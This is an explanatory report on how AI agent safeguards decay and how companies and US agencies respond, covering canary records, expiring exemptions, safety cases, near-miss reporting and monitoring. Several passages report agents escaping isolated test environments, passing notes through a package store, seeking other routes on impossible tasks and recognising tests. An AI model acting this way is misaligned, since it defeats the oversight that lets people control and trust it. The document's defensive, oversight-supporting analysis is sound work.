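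Some methods don't need a list of routes. The boiler company could put an invented customer in its database with a telephone number that the company controls. If a stranger calls that number, the record has left by some route, whether or not anyone knew about it. Security specialists call such bait a canary. US government guidance published in October recommends canaries for detecting agents that have exceeded their limits, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. Companies can also search for unknown routes. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes teams of the company's strongest models continually trying to reach the internet from their isolated environments, or to contact agents they should be separated from. A failed search does not prove that a system is closed, as Anderson pointed out in 1972.

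Planted tests become less reliable if nobody renews them. An invented customer with an old eight-digit number would keep triggering the outdated filter, making it appear to work. Someone might exempt test messages from the usual alerts to avoid interrupting colleagues, and then the tests would no longer cover the alerts. Human approvers may learn to recognise the invented names. Models may also recognise tests, and The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI now advises developers to track whether they do.

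### Exemptions that expire

An exemption usually lasts until somebody removes it. An expiry date restores the safeguard automatically unless somebody renews the exemption. With one, the boiler company's exempted test account would have stopped working long before a colleague used it to e-mail real customers.

Suppose a company grants four exemptions a month. Without expiry dates, 96 would be open after two years. If each expired after three months and none were renewed, 12 would be open. If staff renewed 80 percent at each expiry, about 50 would be open. The benefit of expiry dates therefore depends heavily on whether anyone reviews renewals before approving them. Someone restoring an exemption that expired during urgent work may well choose the longest period available.

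Anthropic has reduced standing access, meaning permissions that remain in force whether or not anyone is using them, to systems that contain model weights or customer data. OpenAI has reduced it in its research environments, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). These changes show that both companies regard lasting permissions as a risk, but not how much of that risk an expiry date removes.

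### Safety cases that follow the system

A safety case connects these checks to a conclusion. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Engineers developed the method in industries where failures can kill people.

The main claim in the boiler company's safety case might be that the assistant doesn't leak customer data. This would rest on narrower claims, for example that all outgoing text passes through the filter and that the filter recognises every customer number. Each would need evidence, such as a dated test. When an engineer adds the courier tool, the evidence that all outgoing text passes through the filter no longer covers the whole system. The main claim then lacks support until somebody reopens the case and tests the new route.

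Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, want safety cases to include measurements taken over time and in realistic work, because a system can pass a fixed test and still become unsafe over many sessions. For the boiler company, this could mean a monthly count of planted tests that got through. The paper is a perspective piece and presents no new data on whether the measurements would help.

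OpenAI has started to adopt safety cases. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, the company argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. The accompanying guidelines include checking training data, attacking the developer's own isolation measures to find gaps, and storing records of agents' actions where nobody can alter them. They don't cover the use of a model after training.

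By 18 November, OpenAI had reported introducing safety cases. It now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before public release. The company also says it held back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model needed more time to meet the company's standards. This suggests that those standards can delay a product, but not that a safety case caused the delay or that the delay prevented harm.

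Making documentation a condition for continuing a training run is sensible, because it prevents the run from continuing unnoticed after the documentation lapses. The content can still become outdated, because authors who are short of time may copy last quarter's argument and update only the numbers. A safety case also doesn't cover routes its authors never considered, just as Anthropic's February risk report left out its contractor platforms.

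### Near misses and the October practices

Employees sometimes notice a gap before it causes harm. Suppose someone at the boiler company sees a customer's door code in a draft delivery note and deletes it. Unless she also reports it, her colleagues may not find out that the notes field has no filter, and the next code may go out.

On 16 October 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA issued guidance with ten voluntary practices for organisations that train and test highly capable agents. The guidance covers control incidents, in which agents exceed their limits on their own initiative, and near misses. The US government now calls AI "super intelligence", or SI. According to The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, an "SI control near-miss" is an event that didn't become an incident but carried a reasonably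 foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

The agencies ask companies to report both kinds of event voluntarily to NIST and the NSA. Before operators restart agents after an incident, the agencies want them to confirm that monitors, logs, network limits and shutdown mechanisms work. They also want operators to check that the new controls would have caught the incident, for instance by replaying the recording. This is retesting after a failure instead of after a change. If OpenAI had replayed its agents' earlier messages before restarting its tests in July, it might have found that the package store could still carry notes.

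An opinion article in Eurasia Review proposes a common record for these events. The record would state the agent's task and tools, what the agent did beyond the task, how the problem was detected and contained, any effect on outsiders, and the conditions under which work resumed. It would keep observed behaviour separate from guesses about the agent's intentions. To be useful for studying drift, the record would also need to include which components had changed recently and when the failed safeguard had last passed a test.

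The best evidence that shared reports help comes from full incidents. OpenAI's disclosure in July prompted the search in which Anthropic found its own incidents. In a letter to Anthropic, the Office of Representative Casar observed that nothing in the company's account suggested its own systems would ever have caught them. Reports of near misses might prompt similar searches before anyone outside the company is affected, but the 2026 cases don't test this.

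Staff report fewer events when they come to see them as normal or get no response to their reports. Companies may also write fewer reports if they expect them to appear in court. The National Law Review expects the new definitions to influence contracts, insurance questionnaires and evidence in lawsuits, and notes that the practices don't address legal privilege.

A falling number of reports is therefore hard to interpret, but planted events can also help here. Suppose staff report 20 real near misses in spring and 12 in autumn, along with eight of ten planted ones in spring and three of ten in autumn. Dividing the number of real reports by the share of planted events reported gives an estimated 20 / 0.8 = 25 near misses in spring and 12 / 0.3 = 40 in autumn, so near misses would have become more common while reports fell. These estimates are rough with only ten planted events each time,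 but they are a reason not to treat the drop in reports as an improvement.

In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga objects that the monitoring recommended in the October practices leaves out the logins and access tokens through which agents act. He has a commercial interest in the subject, but the boiler company's sub-agent with a borrowed login is an example of this gap. The practices also define a control incident mainly by what an agent does, so an outdated filter would count at most as a near miss, and only if someone could reasonably have foreseen that an agent would cause an incident because of it. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST is considering separate guidance on malfunctions and other unintended actions that may cause harm. That guidance could cover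 more of the gradual failures.

### Commitments and measured effects

Most of Anthropic's August announcement consists of commitments. The company concluded that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It now asks outside evaluators to verify that the environment is isolated before every evaluation and to have the model search for a way out under close supervision. It also asks them to confirm that each task has a solution, since agents given an impossible task often look for other routes. Anthropic has resumed outside evaluations under these practices, but its announcement contains no data on how well evaluators follow them or how many failures the practices prevent.

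One of the practices keeps a rule valid when the system around it changes. Anthropic wants prompts to say "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The first sentence still applies if somebody connects the network by mistake, which would make the second false. The boiler company could do the same by telling its assistant never to put medical details in any outgoing text, instead of telling it that a filter will remove them.

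According to Help Net Security, OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising. If it looks like a serious breach and the responders can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are now expected to pause the activity by default. In June, by contrast, on-call staff had advised that the test could continue.

In a replay of the July incident, OpenAI's expanded monitoring raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, and in September it flagged a real escape within 15 minutes, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The September result is stronger evidence because OpenAI had built the monitoring with the July incident in mind. Both figures come from the company, and neither shows how many escapes the monitoring missed.

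The monitoring adds an estimated 20 percent to the computing needed for the activity it covers. OpenAI accepted the extra computing a few weeks after a serious incident, when it was easy to justify. If the company later wants to save money, it could sample less of the activity or exempt models that seem safe. Outsiders could see whether that happens if OpenAI published the share of activity it monitors every few months.
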